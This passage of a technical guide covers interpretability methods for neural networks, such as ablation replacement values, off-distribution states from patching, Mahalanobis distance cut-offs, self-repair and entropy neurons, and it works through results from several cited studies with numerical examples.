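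*BehaviorBox* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name groups of words found by a sparse autoencoder, then to check those names in a second round. The researchers still had to rewrite some names and discard groups with no coherent theme. An analyst who does the same should report how many descriptions they rewrote and how many groups they discarded, because the remaining descriptions will look better than the method's usual output.

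Using labels from a model can also change which score works best. In three settings, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the true labels of images with probabilities from SigLIP. AUPRC, calculated with the labels as predictors of activity, then ranked known concepts better than correlation did in all three settings, by 0.01 to 0.05. This may be because AUPRC uses only the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't matter if they are all too high or too low.

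## Checking that an intervention keeps the model in states it reaches by itself

Only an intervention can show that a neuron affects the output, however well a description fits the neuron. An ablation or a patch puts the model into an artificial internal state, and the analyst assumes that the model's response shows how it works on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, point out that researchers often don't test this assumption, even though some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. If the model fails in a state it never reaches by itself, the failure may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

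### Choosing the replacement value

Let $a(x)$ be a neuron's activation on input $x$. Researchers have used at least five replacements for it.

| Method | Replacement value | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Shifts the neuron's average level, often far from its usual values |
| Mean ablation | The average of $a(x')$ over a dataset | Keeps the average level, but may use a value the neuron seldom takes |
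| Resampling | $a(x')$ for a random other input $x'$ | Keeps the neuron's range of values, but inserts information about the wrong input |
| Peak ablation | The midpoint of the fullest histogram bin | Shifts the average level to the most common value |
| Optimal ablation | $\arg\min_c \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_c(x), M(x))\big]$ | Shifts the level to wherever the output changes least |

In the last row, $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_c(x)$ is its output with the neuron fixed at $c$, and $L$ measures the difference between them.

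All five methods remove everything the activation reveals about the current input, because the replacement value doesn't depend on that input, but they can give very different results. Suppose the output is proportional to the activation, and the analyst measures the average squared change in the output. For a neuron with mean activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the effect is proportional to $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ under zero ablation, $\sigma^2$ under mean ablation and $2\sigma^2$ under resampling. With a mean of 2.53 and a standard deviation of 0.12, close to the typical values in Yavuz's pilot study, these expressions equal 6.42, 0.014 and 0.029. Zero ablation therefore makes the neuron look about 445 times as important as mean ablation does.

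*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, which is the insertion of false information. Spoofing makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state it never reached in training. Deletion is the same for every method in the table. The average damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant, which optimal ablation uses. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

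They tested this on GPT-2 small, with prompts that mention two people and require the model to name the right one. They ablated each attention head and MLP block separately. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. On this reasoning, most of the damage measured by the older methods came from spoofing. The gap may be smaller for a single neuron, because optimal ablation can adjust only one value there, compared with 768 coordinates in a block's output.

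There is no formula for the best constant, so optimal ablation uses gradient descent to search for it, starting from the mean. The search minimises damage to the output, not distance from ordinary states, so it can settle on a value the neuron never takes. The method also doesn't measure a neuron's constant contribution. If the model needs a neuron to stay near 2.5 but doesn't use its small variations, the damage will be close to zero.

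In 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues compared the other four methods by ablating random coordinates of attention outputs. The table shows the loss (lower is better) after they ablated half of these coordinates.

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 4.52 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.33 | 7.85 |
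| ViT Base (images) | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 3.22 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three language models, but its lead over mean ablation was small. In OPT the lead was 0.16, while the mean-ablation results varied by 0.14 across three random selections of coordinates. However, with 90% of the coordinates ablated, one resampling variant had the lowest loss in RoBERTa. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Most of these are unlike ordinary inputs, which put resampling at a disadvantage, so the results don't apply directly to resampling from real text.

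Researchers still disagree about whether to set neurons to zero or to their average activation (mean ablation). Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied models that score a chatbot's responses. They zeroed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on data about harmlessness, and accuracy on harmlessness tasks fell by an average of 12 points. They rejected mean ablation because its results varied more between models. But consistent results don't show that the model reaches the altered states by itself, and zeroing moves neurons with high average activation furthest from their usual level. Mean ablation of the same neurons would show how much of the 12-point drop came from that change in level.

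### How ordinary values combine into an unusual state

Resampling and patching use values that the neuron really takes, but the combination with the other neurons may be new. Grant and colleagues prove this with two coordinates. Suppose the ordinary states fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from its centre, one input produces the state $(r, 0)$ and another produces $(0, r)$. If the analyst patches the first coordinate from the first input into the second, the new state is $(r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

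$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

which is outside the disc. Not every patch leaves the disc. If the ordinary states were spread evenly over it, about 9.5% of random patches would land outside.

The general theorem, which holds for any number of coordinates, is that patching always stays within the ordinary region only if that region contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Among convex regions, which have no dents or holes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes meet this condition. If a region doesn't meet it, some patches leave the region, but the theorem doesn't establish how many do or whether the output changes.

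Correlated neurons can take the state much further out than a factor of 1.41. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations and allows for correlation:

$$D = \sqrt{(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

The Mahalanobis distance $\sqrt{(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$ measures how far a state $\mathbf{h}$ is from ordinary states, which have mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The states (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both have a distance of 2.0, which is not unusual. Patching the second neuron's value from (−2, −2) into (2, 2) gives (2, −2), which has a distance of 12.6.

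Grant and colleagues also tested three kinds of intervention on language models. One added the difference between two groups' average hidden states, another replaced hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and the third used distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns which directions in the hidden state carry a chosen variable, then swaps the values along those directions between inputs. They compared altered and ordinary states using the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, the altered states were further from a set of ordinary states than a second set of ordinary states was. None of the interventions targeted an individual MLP neuron. The researchers stress that a divergence doesn't by itself make a finding wrong.

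### Harmless and harmful divergence

A divergence from the model's natural states is harmless to a claim about the output if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. Suppose neurons A and B usually rise and fall together, and later layers use only the sign of B. If both neurons are near 5 on one input and near 1 on another, patching B from the second input into the first puts (A, B) near (5, 1), a state that never occurs naturally. The output doesn't change because B is still positive, but the state would still be a problem for a claim about how much B contributes to some intermediate sum.

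For a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns class A if the total of three units is positive. The units are

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Class A has two ordinary states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to a class B state should turn that state into class A.

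| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first state, plus difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second state, plus difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the class A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention works in both cases, but in the first it works only through $u_3$, which is inactive in all four ordinary states. Someone who looked only at the output would take the intervention's success as confirmation that the difference vector captures how the network recognises class A.

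As a test, Grant and colleagues move the altered state to the nearest point between the two class A states. The total falls to 0, and they conclude that the divergence caused the original effect. The last row of the table weakens this argument, because the network doesn't assign that point, the average of the two class A states, to class A either.

Some harmful effects of an intervention appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, the output also depends on a context value. The first altered state makes the network switch to a third class once this value exceeds 0.75, while no ordinary state causes the switch below 1.25. An analyst who tested only low context values would miss the problem. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend repeating interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence that affects later layers.

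Patching a single neuron can be just as misleading. Suppose the output is $h_1 - h_2 + 0.5h_3 + 0.5h_4$ and the first two neurons are always equal, so they cancel. One input produces activations (1, 1, 1, 1) and output 1, and another produces (3, 3, −1, −1) and output −1. Patching $h_2$ from the second input into the first changes the output from 1 to −1, as if $h_2$ determined the output, although on ordinary inputs $h_3$ and $h_4$ determine it. The paper acknowledges that exact cancellation is unlikely in real models.

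### Training an intervention to stay close

The paper's remedy applies to methods that learn where to intervene, such as DAS. For each altered state $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, the analyst collects ordinary states in which every variable already has the value that the intervention is meant to produce. Their average, $\mathbf{h}_{CL}$, is the counterfactual latent vector. Training then adds a penalty for moving away from it:

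$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\mathbf{h}} - \mathbf{h}_{CL} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{\mathbf{h}}, \mathbf{h}_{CL})$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought the altered states closer to ordinary ones without making the intervention less accurate. A second version penalises only the directions that carry the variables. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this second penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS training. Accuracy was above 99% with both methods.

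The researchers also tested whether an intervention is more reliable on new classes when it keeps the model closer to states it reaches by itself. Over 30 training runs, accuracy on classes absent from training fell as the distance from those states grew, with a slope of −0.34 and an $R^2$ of 0.73. At that slope, reducing the distance by 0.025 would raise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but it relies on the runs being independent and the errors being roughly normal. The runs shared two sets of classes and five random seeds, and the errors had a kurtosis of 10.7.

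This remedy works by choosing a different direction, so it can't be used when the claim is about a particular neuron. The analyst can instead patch from inputs that resemble the target in other respects. Li and Janson describe a common version for text, which changes only the words relevant to the task. The replacement fits better with the other neurons but retains some information about the original input, so the measured effect may be smaller than the neuron's full contribution.

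### Measuring the distance

An analyst can check an ablation or patch in five steps:

1. Record the layer's state on ordinary inputs of the same kind as the test inputs, at the same token position. Put some documents in a fitting set and the rest in a held-out set.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance from the fitting set, and calculate the distance of every held-out state.
3. Set the cut-off at the distance that 5% of held-out states exceed.
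4. Calculate the distance of every altered state, and report the share beyond the cut-off.
5. Estimate the effect again from the altered states within the cut-off.

The measurement has to include neurons that the intervention didn't change. In the earlier example, the patched neuron's value in the state (2, −2) is only two standard deviations from its mean. Keeping only the layer's top principal components can also hide how unusual the state is. The first component for those two neurons is the direction in which they rise and fall together, and (2, −2) is exactly at the mean along it. An analyst who keeps only some of the components should also measure how far the state lies from the space those components span.

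A state can also be too close to the mean. If the analyst mean-ablates ten neurons and measures the distance over only those ten, it is 0 on every input. If the ten activations are normally distributed, fewer than 2 in 10,000 ordinary states have a distance below 1. An analyst who checks only for large distances would miss this problem, so the check should also cover unusually small ones.

### Why a fixed cut-off of 2 fails

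*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library that makes this kind of check when it patches reward models. The library fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary activations and, by default, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from that distribution exceeds 2. The documentation describes this as a distance in standard deviations, and the formula doesn't rescale it for the number of coordinates.

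Two standard deviations is a sensible limit for one coordinate, but the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ adds up contributions from all $d$ coordinates. If the states are normally distributed with known mean and covariance, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. Its mean is $d$, so a typical distance is about $\sqrt{d}$.

| Coordinates | Ordinary states with a distance above 2 | Cut-off that 5% of ordinary states exceed |
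|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 2.45 |
| 5 | 54.9% | 3.33 |
| 10 | 94.7% | 4.28 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 11.2 |
| 4,096 | Almost 100% | 65.2 |

The last row applies to the two models Nadaf tested, whose components each output 4,096 numbers. The default will flag almost every patch, including one that changes nothing, unless the code rescales the distance in a way the documentation doesn't mention.

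The error also affects the library's next step, which labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is under 10% of the original difference in reward, and pernicious otherwise. If the library flags every patch, "pernicious" just means that the effect is large. The reliability score, which is one minus the share of pernicious components, would then be low for any model in which many components matter. Even with a correct cut-off, a large effect in an unusual state doesn't show that the unusual state caused the effect. Nadaf also credits the 2025 paper with showing that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious, but that paper measured how far states diverged, not how many effects were spurious.

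The analyst can correct the cut-off by taking the square root of the chi-squared quantile, which is $\sqrt{18.31} = 4.28$ for ten coordinates at 5%. This works only if the states are close to normal and the fitting set is large. With 100 coordinates and 200 independent fitting states, the average $D^2$ is about 100 on the fitting set but 204 on new states. The chi-squared cut-off of 11.2 for $D$ would flag about 99% of new ordinary states. With fewer fitting states than coordinates, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the analyst can't calculate the distance without simplifying the matrix or reducing the number of coordinates.

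An empirical quantile from held-out states avoids both assumptions, because the held-out distances already reflect heavy tails and errors in the fitted covariance. Estimating the quantile still requires enough independent documents.

### Does the effect survive among close states?

Suppose an analyst patches one neuron on 400 prompts and measures the state using that neuron and nine others correlated with it. Of 1,000 held-out ordinary states, 50 have a distance above 5.1, so the analyst sets the cut-off at 5.1 instead of the 4.28 expected for normally distributed data. The patch lowers the score margin between the right and wrong answers by 1.5 on average.

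| Altered states | Prompts | Average change in activation | Average fall in margin | Fall per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the cut-off | 160 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Beyond the cut-off | 240 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.15 |

Most of the average effect comes from states unlike the held-out ones. The margin falls 87% less in the close states than in the distant ones, but this exaggerates the role of divergence because the patches that produced close states also changed the activation less. Per unit of activation change, the margin falls only 48% less. A fairer comparison would match close and distant states with similar changes in activation. The analyst should report 0.3 as the effect in ordinary states, and give the average of 1.5 only alongside the share of prompts beyond the cut-off. If no altered states fall within the cut-off, the experiment can't separate the neuron's ordinary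 role from the effect of an unusual state.

Grant and colleagues suggest a further test for the distant states. For each one, the analyst finds the nearest ordinary states of the intended class, fits a flat surface through them, and takes the part of the altered state that lies off this surface. The analyst then adds that part to many other ordinary states to see whether it changes the output by itself. If the output barely changes for any of them, the divergence is probably harmless to claims about the output, though the test can miss effects that appear only in contexts the analyst didn't try. The analyst can also look for later neurons that are active after the patch but never on ordinary inputs, a check that would have exposed $u_3$ in the small network.

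## Reading an ablation when other parts of the model respond

An ablation can give a misleading estimate of a neuron's contribution even if it leaves the model in an ordinary state. Analysts usually treat the drop in the output as the neuron's contribution. This assumes that no other part of the model can do the same job and that later components don't offset the loss. If either assumption is false, the drop can be far smaller than the neuron's contribution in the intact model.

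Suppose neurons A and B are both active, and a later neuron gives the right answer a margin of 4 if at least one of them is active. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. Ablating both reduces the margin to 0. The single ablations therefore suggest that neither neuron matters, although the two neurons together produce the whole margin.

The analyst can expose the problem by ablating both neurons and then restoring one. The margin returns to 4, whichever neuron is restored. If the later neuron instead needed both A and B, ablating either one alone would lower the margin by 4, and restoring only one after ablating both would not raise it. An analyst who both removes and restores neurons can therefore tell these cases apart.

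In this example of redundancy, B does the same thing before and after A is ablated. In self-repair, a later component changes its output after the ablation and offsets part of the loss.

### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two measures of a component's importance. The total effect is the change in the output when the analyst replaces the component's value and lets later components respond. The direct effect is the change when the analyst replaces the value but holds every other component at its original value.

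Their toy model has an input $u$, a component $x = u$, and an output $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a second component that can respond to $x$. In the table, $u$ is 3, and ablating $x$ means setting it to 0.

| Circuit | Rule for $f$ | Intact output | Output after ablation, $f$ responds | Output after ablation, $f$ held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $-x$ | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Self-repair | 0 if $x = u$, otherwise $u$ | 3 | 3 | 0 |

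Both circuits have a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of −3, so we can't tell them apart from these two numbers. In the erasure circuit, $f$ already cancels $x$ before the ablation, while in the self-repair circuit, $f$ is inactive until $x$ is removed.

In a language model, the final hidden state is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks. The model divides this sum by a measure of its size, a step called the final normalisation, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each possible next token. If the divisor stays fixed, each component adds a separate amount to a logit, called its direct effect. A neuron's total effect also includes the changes it causes in later layers. An early-layer neuron may therefore have almost no direct effect but a large total effect. Neither measure is the neuron's "true"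 contribution.

### What the first studies found

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing each layer's output with values from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also damage the layers after it.

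They found that ablating one attention layer sometimes made a later attention layer contribute more to the model's preferred token. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce that token's logit, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect. For attention layer 23 of 32, a straight line explained 92% of the variance. The compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training, which researchers had previously suspected as the cause.

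Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

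Part of this came from the final normalisation, which isn't a component anyone would suspect of compensating. Removing a head's output usually makes the hidden state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$ and no later component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

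Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the direct effect because the divisor scales the whole logit.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They rightly treat this figure as a rough indication. They limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% before averaging, which can create a positive average from noise. For example, shares of 30% and −30% average 0% before this step and 15% after it. Elsewhere, the paper describes the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the first example, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair.

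The other cause was a small number of neurons in the last MLP layer that partly erase what the head writes. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the most compensating neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The compensating neurons varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some adding to the compensation and some reducing it, so the top few can together compensate for more than the whole layer does.

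Compensation also varied widely between tokens for the same head, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

### Every replacement value is a dose

In the preprint *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that compensating components already oppose the ablated one in the intact model, as in McGrath and colleagues' erasure circuit, and that the ablation merely releases this opposition. A single ablation can't test this because it gives only one data point, so they varied the strength of the intervention.

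Their method needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let $a(x)$ be a neuron's activation on one prompt and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is $m = (a(x) + a(x'))/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

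A dose of +1 is the neuron's own value, −1 is its partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two prompts.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2. For the true statement, $\Delta$ is 2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/2 = +2. For the false statement, $\Delta$ and the dose are both −2. Zero ablation therefore doubles the neuron's signal on the true statement and both inverts and doubles it on the false one, instead of removing it.

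The next table compares other replacements, assuming that each unit of dose adds 1 to the margin in favour of the right answer.

| Replacement value | Dose, true statement | Dose, false statement | Change in margin, true | Change in margin, false | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +2 | −2 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Midpoint, 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dataset mean, if 2.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −1 |
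| 3, from another false statement | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The first four replacements have the same average effect on a balanced dataset, so an analyst who reports only that average won't see how they differ. The difference appears when the classes are unbalanced. If 80% of the statements are true, zero ablation changes the average margin by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the neuron seems to harm the model's answers.

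The dose also depends on the pair. If another pair has activations of 1.9 and 2.1, the midpoint is again 2 but the contrast is only 0.2, so zero ablation gives doses of +20 and −20. Replacing the activation with the dataset mean of 2.4 still gives −4 and +4. The same replacement value can therefore be a mild intervention on some prompts and an extreme one on others. This variation in dose may explain some of the noise in earlier studies, but nobody has tested that on ordinary text, where most prompts have no natural partner.

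### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models whether simple factual statements, such as ones about people and places, were true. They made each false statement by replacing the correct answer in a true one with a wrong answer of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They measured the output as a margin, the difference between the average logit of tokens for "true" and that of tokens for "false", signed so that it is positive when the right answer has the higher average.

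In each model, a core of one or two MLP neurons supported the right answer. Later directions were then tested, most of them MLP neurons and the rest parts of attention heads or combinations of MLP outputs. These directions were chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity.

To measure a direction's contribution, they set the core to a dose $\lambda$, then replaced the direction's value with the one it takes on the partner prompt under the same intervention. The resulting fall in the margin is the direction's contribution $E_r(\lambda)$. It is a total effect, since everything after the direction can respond, and it is negative if the direction opposes the right answer. Between the doses −1 and +1, they found that

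$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution when the core carries no signal and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. They call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

For example, one neuron in the last layer of Mistral has an intercept and a slope of −0.40 each on true statements. The line gives a contribution of −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 when the core is at its midpoint, and about 0 when the core takes its partner's value. Someone who compared only the first two would record 0.40 of compensation, but the neuron's contribution against the right answer shrinks because the core's signal is weaker, not because the neuron has taken over any of the core's function.

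| Model | Core neurons | Fall in margin when the core takes its partner's value | Later directions tested | Slope reliably not zero | Counterweights | Relays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 52.7% | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 53.9% | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 54.9% | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 56.6% | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| All | | | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 |

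The core accounts for just over a quarter of the effect, which is still remarkable for one or two neurons. Ahmad and colleagues' figure of more than half is too high, because the full effect is a 200% fall in the margin. Giving every component its value from the partner prompt would turn each prompt into its partner and so reverse the margin.

The count of 68 comes from a test with a false discovery rate of 5% within each model. The test shows that these directions respond to the core, but not that their responses are linear. To check linearity, the researchers fitted lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran doses of +½ and −½. The median error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is evidence against components that stay idle until the core fails. But the new doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves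 might fit equally well, as the researchers acknowledge. The lines also need separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, the predictions for Mistral were worse than using each direction's average.

Directions whose input weights more closely matched the core's output weights tended to have slopes of larger magnitude, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match doesn't predict the slope's sign. The featured directions also responded in the versions of the models without instruction tuning, so the tuning didn't create the effect. In GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing which of two people to name, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

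The results for the four large models are limited to one task and a single answer token. The high proportion of counterweights may be specific to directions chosen for their recognisable vocabulary. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses flatten, and only 10 of the 68 stay on their lines. The study gives good evidence that apparent self-repair can be existing opposition, but doesn't show that it always is.

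### Why 30% and 4.5% don't contradict each other

Ahmad and colleagues also report that renormalisation, the change in the final divisor, explains at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one of around 30%, because the two studies measured different things.

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Ordinary text | Matched true and false statements |
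| Component changed | One attention head | One or two MLP neurons |
| Replacement | Output on unrelated text | Value moved towards, or past, the partner's |
| Output | Logit of the correct next token | Margin between "true" and "false" tokens |
| Response | Difference between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect | Change in one later direction's contribution |
| Role of normalisation | Around 30% of the direct effect | At most 4.5% of the response |

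A 2% change in the divisor adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, and Rushing and Nanda count all of that as self-repair. The same change moves a later neuron's contribution only from −0.80 to −0.816, which is the wrong direction for self-repair because it strengthens the neuron's opposition. In the dose experiments, many directions switched from opposition to support, which rescaling can't cause.

The type of intervention also matters, because removing a large output tends to shrink the hidden state, whereas swapping it for a similar output from a partner prompt may not. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their figure doesn't apply to ablations that delete a component. It comes from one featured neuron in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, on 50 pairs per model, and doesn't cover Mistral. The overall maximum of 4.5% occurred at a dose of −7, while the largest share at −1 was 0.6%.

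### Neurons that act through the normalisation

For some neurons, the change in the divisor is most of the effect. One example is the neuron with which Gurnee and colleagues made GPT-2 medium less certain. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how these entropy neurons work. (Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.)

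An entropy neuron has large output weights, but they point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The neuron therefore adds to the size of the hidden state without adding much to any logit. The final normalisation then divides the hidden state by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron raises the divisor by 25%, the logits become 3.2, 1.6 and 0, and the probabilities become 80%, 16% and 3%. The same token is still the most likely, but the model assigns it a lower probability.

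Many analyses hold the divisor fixed because this makes contributions additive, but they would miss this kind of response. To test for it, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron and measured the average absolute change in the loss, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. They compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 random neurons from the last layer, using 25,600 tokens of text. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the effect of ablating the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it.

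They summarise this as

$$1 - \frac{\text{effect with the divisor frozen}}{\text{effect with the divisor free}}$$

If the loss changes by 0.010 with the divisor free and by 0.002 with it frozen, the result is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. This isn't strictly a share, because the two routes can oppose each other. If a neuron's direct route raises the loss by 0.010 on every token and the divisor lowers it by 0.006, the total change is 0.004 and the result is 1 − 0.010/0.004 = −1.5. The analyst should therefore report both effects as well as the ratio.

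The random neurons didn't have similarly large weights, which was also a weakness of Gurnee and colleagues' comparison. A second result supports the explanation more strongly. Among neurons in the last layer, those whose weights pointed most towards the ignored directions also depended most on the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B.

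Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later removed the mechanism itself in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the varying divisor in each of GPT-2's normalisation layers with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model to adapt. The loss on filtered text rose by only about 0.03 to 0.10. Mean-ablating each of the top three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

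Fine-tuning alone explains some of this change, since the neurons' effects were also much weaker in a control model that kept its normalisation. The effects disappeared completely in the modified model, which is close to mathematically necessary because a neuron that writes only in ignored directions can't affect the logits once the divisor is constant. The modified model was also more confident than the original, as expected if it had lost a way to lower its confidence. But Baroni and colleagues think the increase was too large for entropy neurons to be the only cause.

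The same study shows that a fixed divisor is a poor approximation for ordinary components too. For attention heads in GPT-2 small, estimates with a fixed divisor had an average error of 49% relative to the exact effects. The error was 58% in the fine-tuned control and 0% without normalisation. The exact effects were calculated by subtracting a head's whole output, which resembles zero ablation and tends to change the divisor most, so the error may be smaller for other replacements. Baroni and colleagues also call this exact quantity the direct effect, even though its divisor changes. An analyst who reports a direct effect should therefore say whether the divisor was held fixed.

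### Joint ablations, frozen components and graded doses

The first check is to ablate neurons together. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since a layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million pairs. A method that needs fewer runs is to keep the neuron of interest ablated while ablating each of the others in turn. In the opening example, B's effect would rise from 0 to 4. Looking for neurons whose activations change wouldn't find B, because its activation stays the same. If any one of three neurons is enough to maintain the output, ablating two of them will have no effect either, so the analyst should also ablate the whole group of candidates and restore them one at a time.

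The second check is to freeze later components. The analyst runs the ablation four times, with later attention and MLP blocks either free to change or held at their original outputs, and the final divisor either free to change or frozen. The table continues the example of a component with a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit of 15, and assumes that later components restore 0.17.

| | Divisor frozen | Divisor free |
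|---|---|---|
| Later components frozen | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| Later components free | −0.33 | −0.04 |

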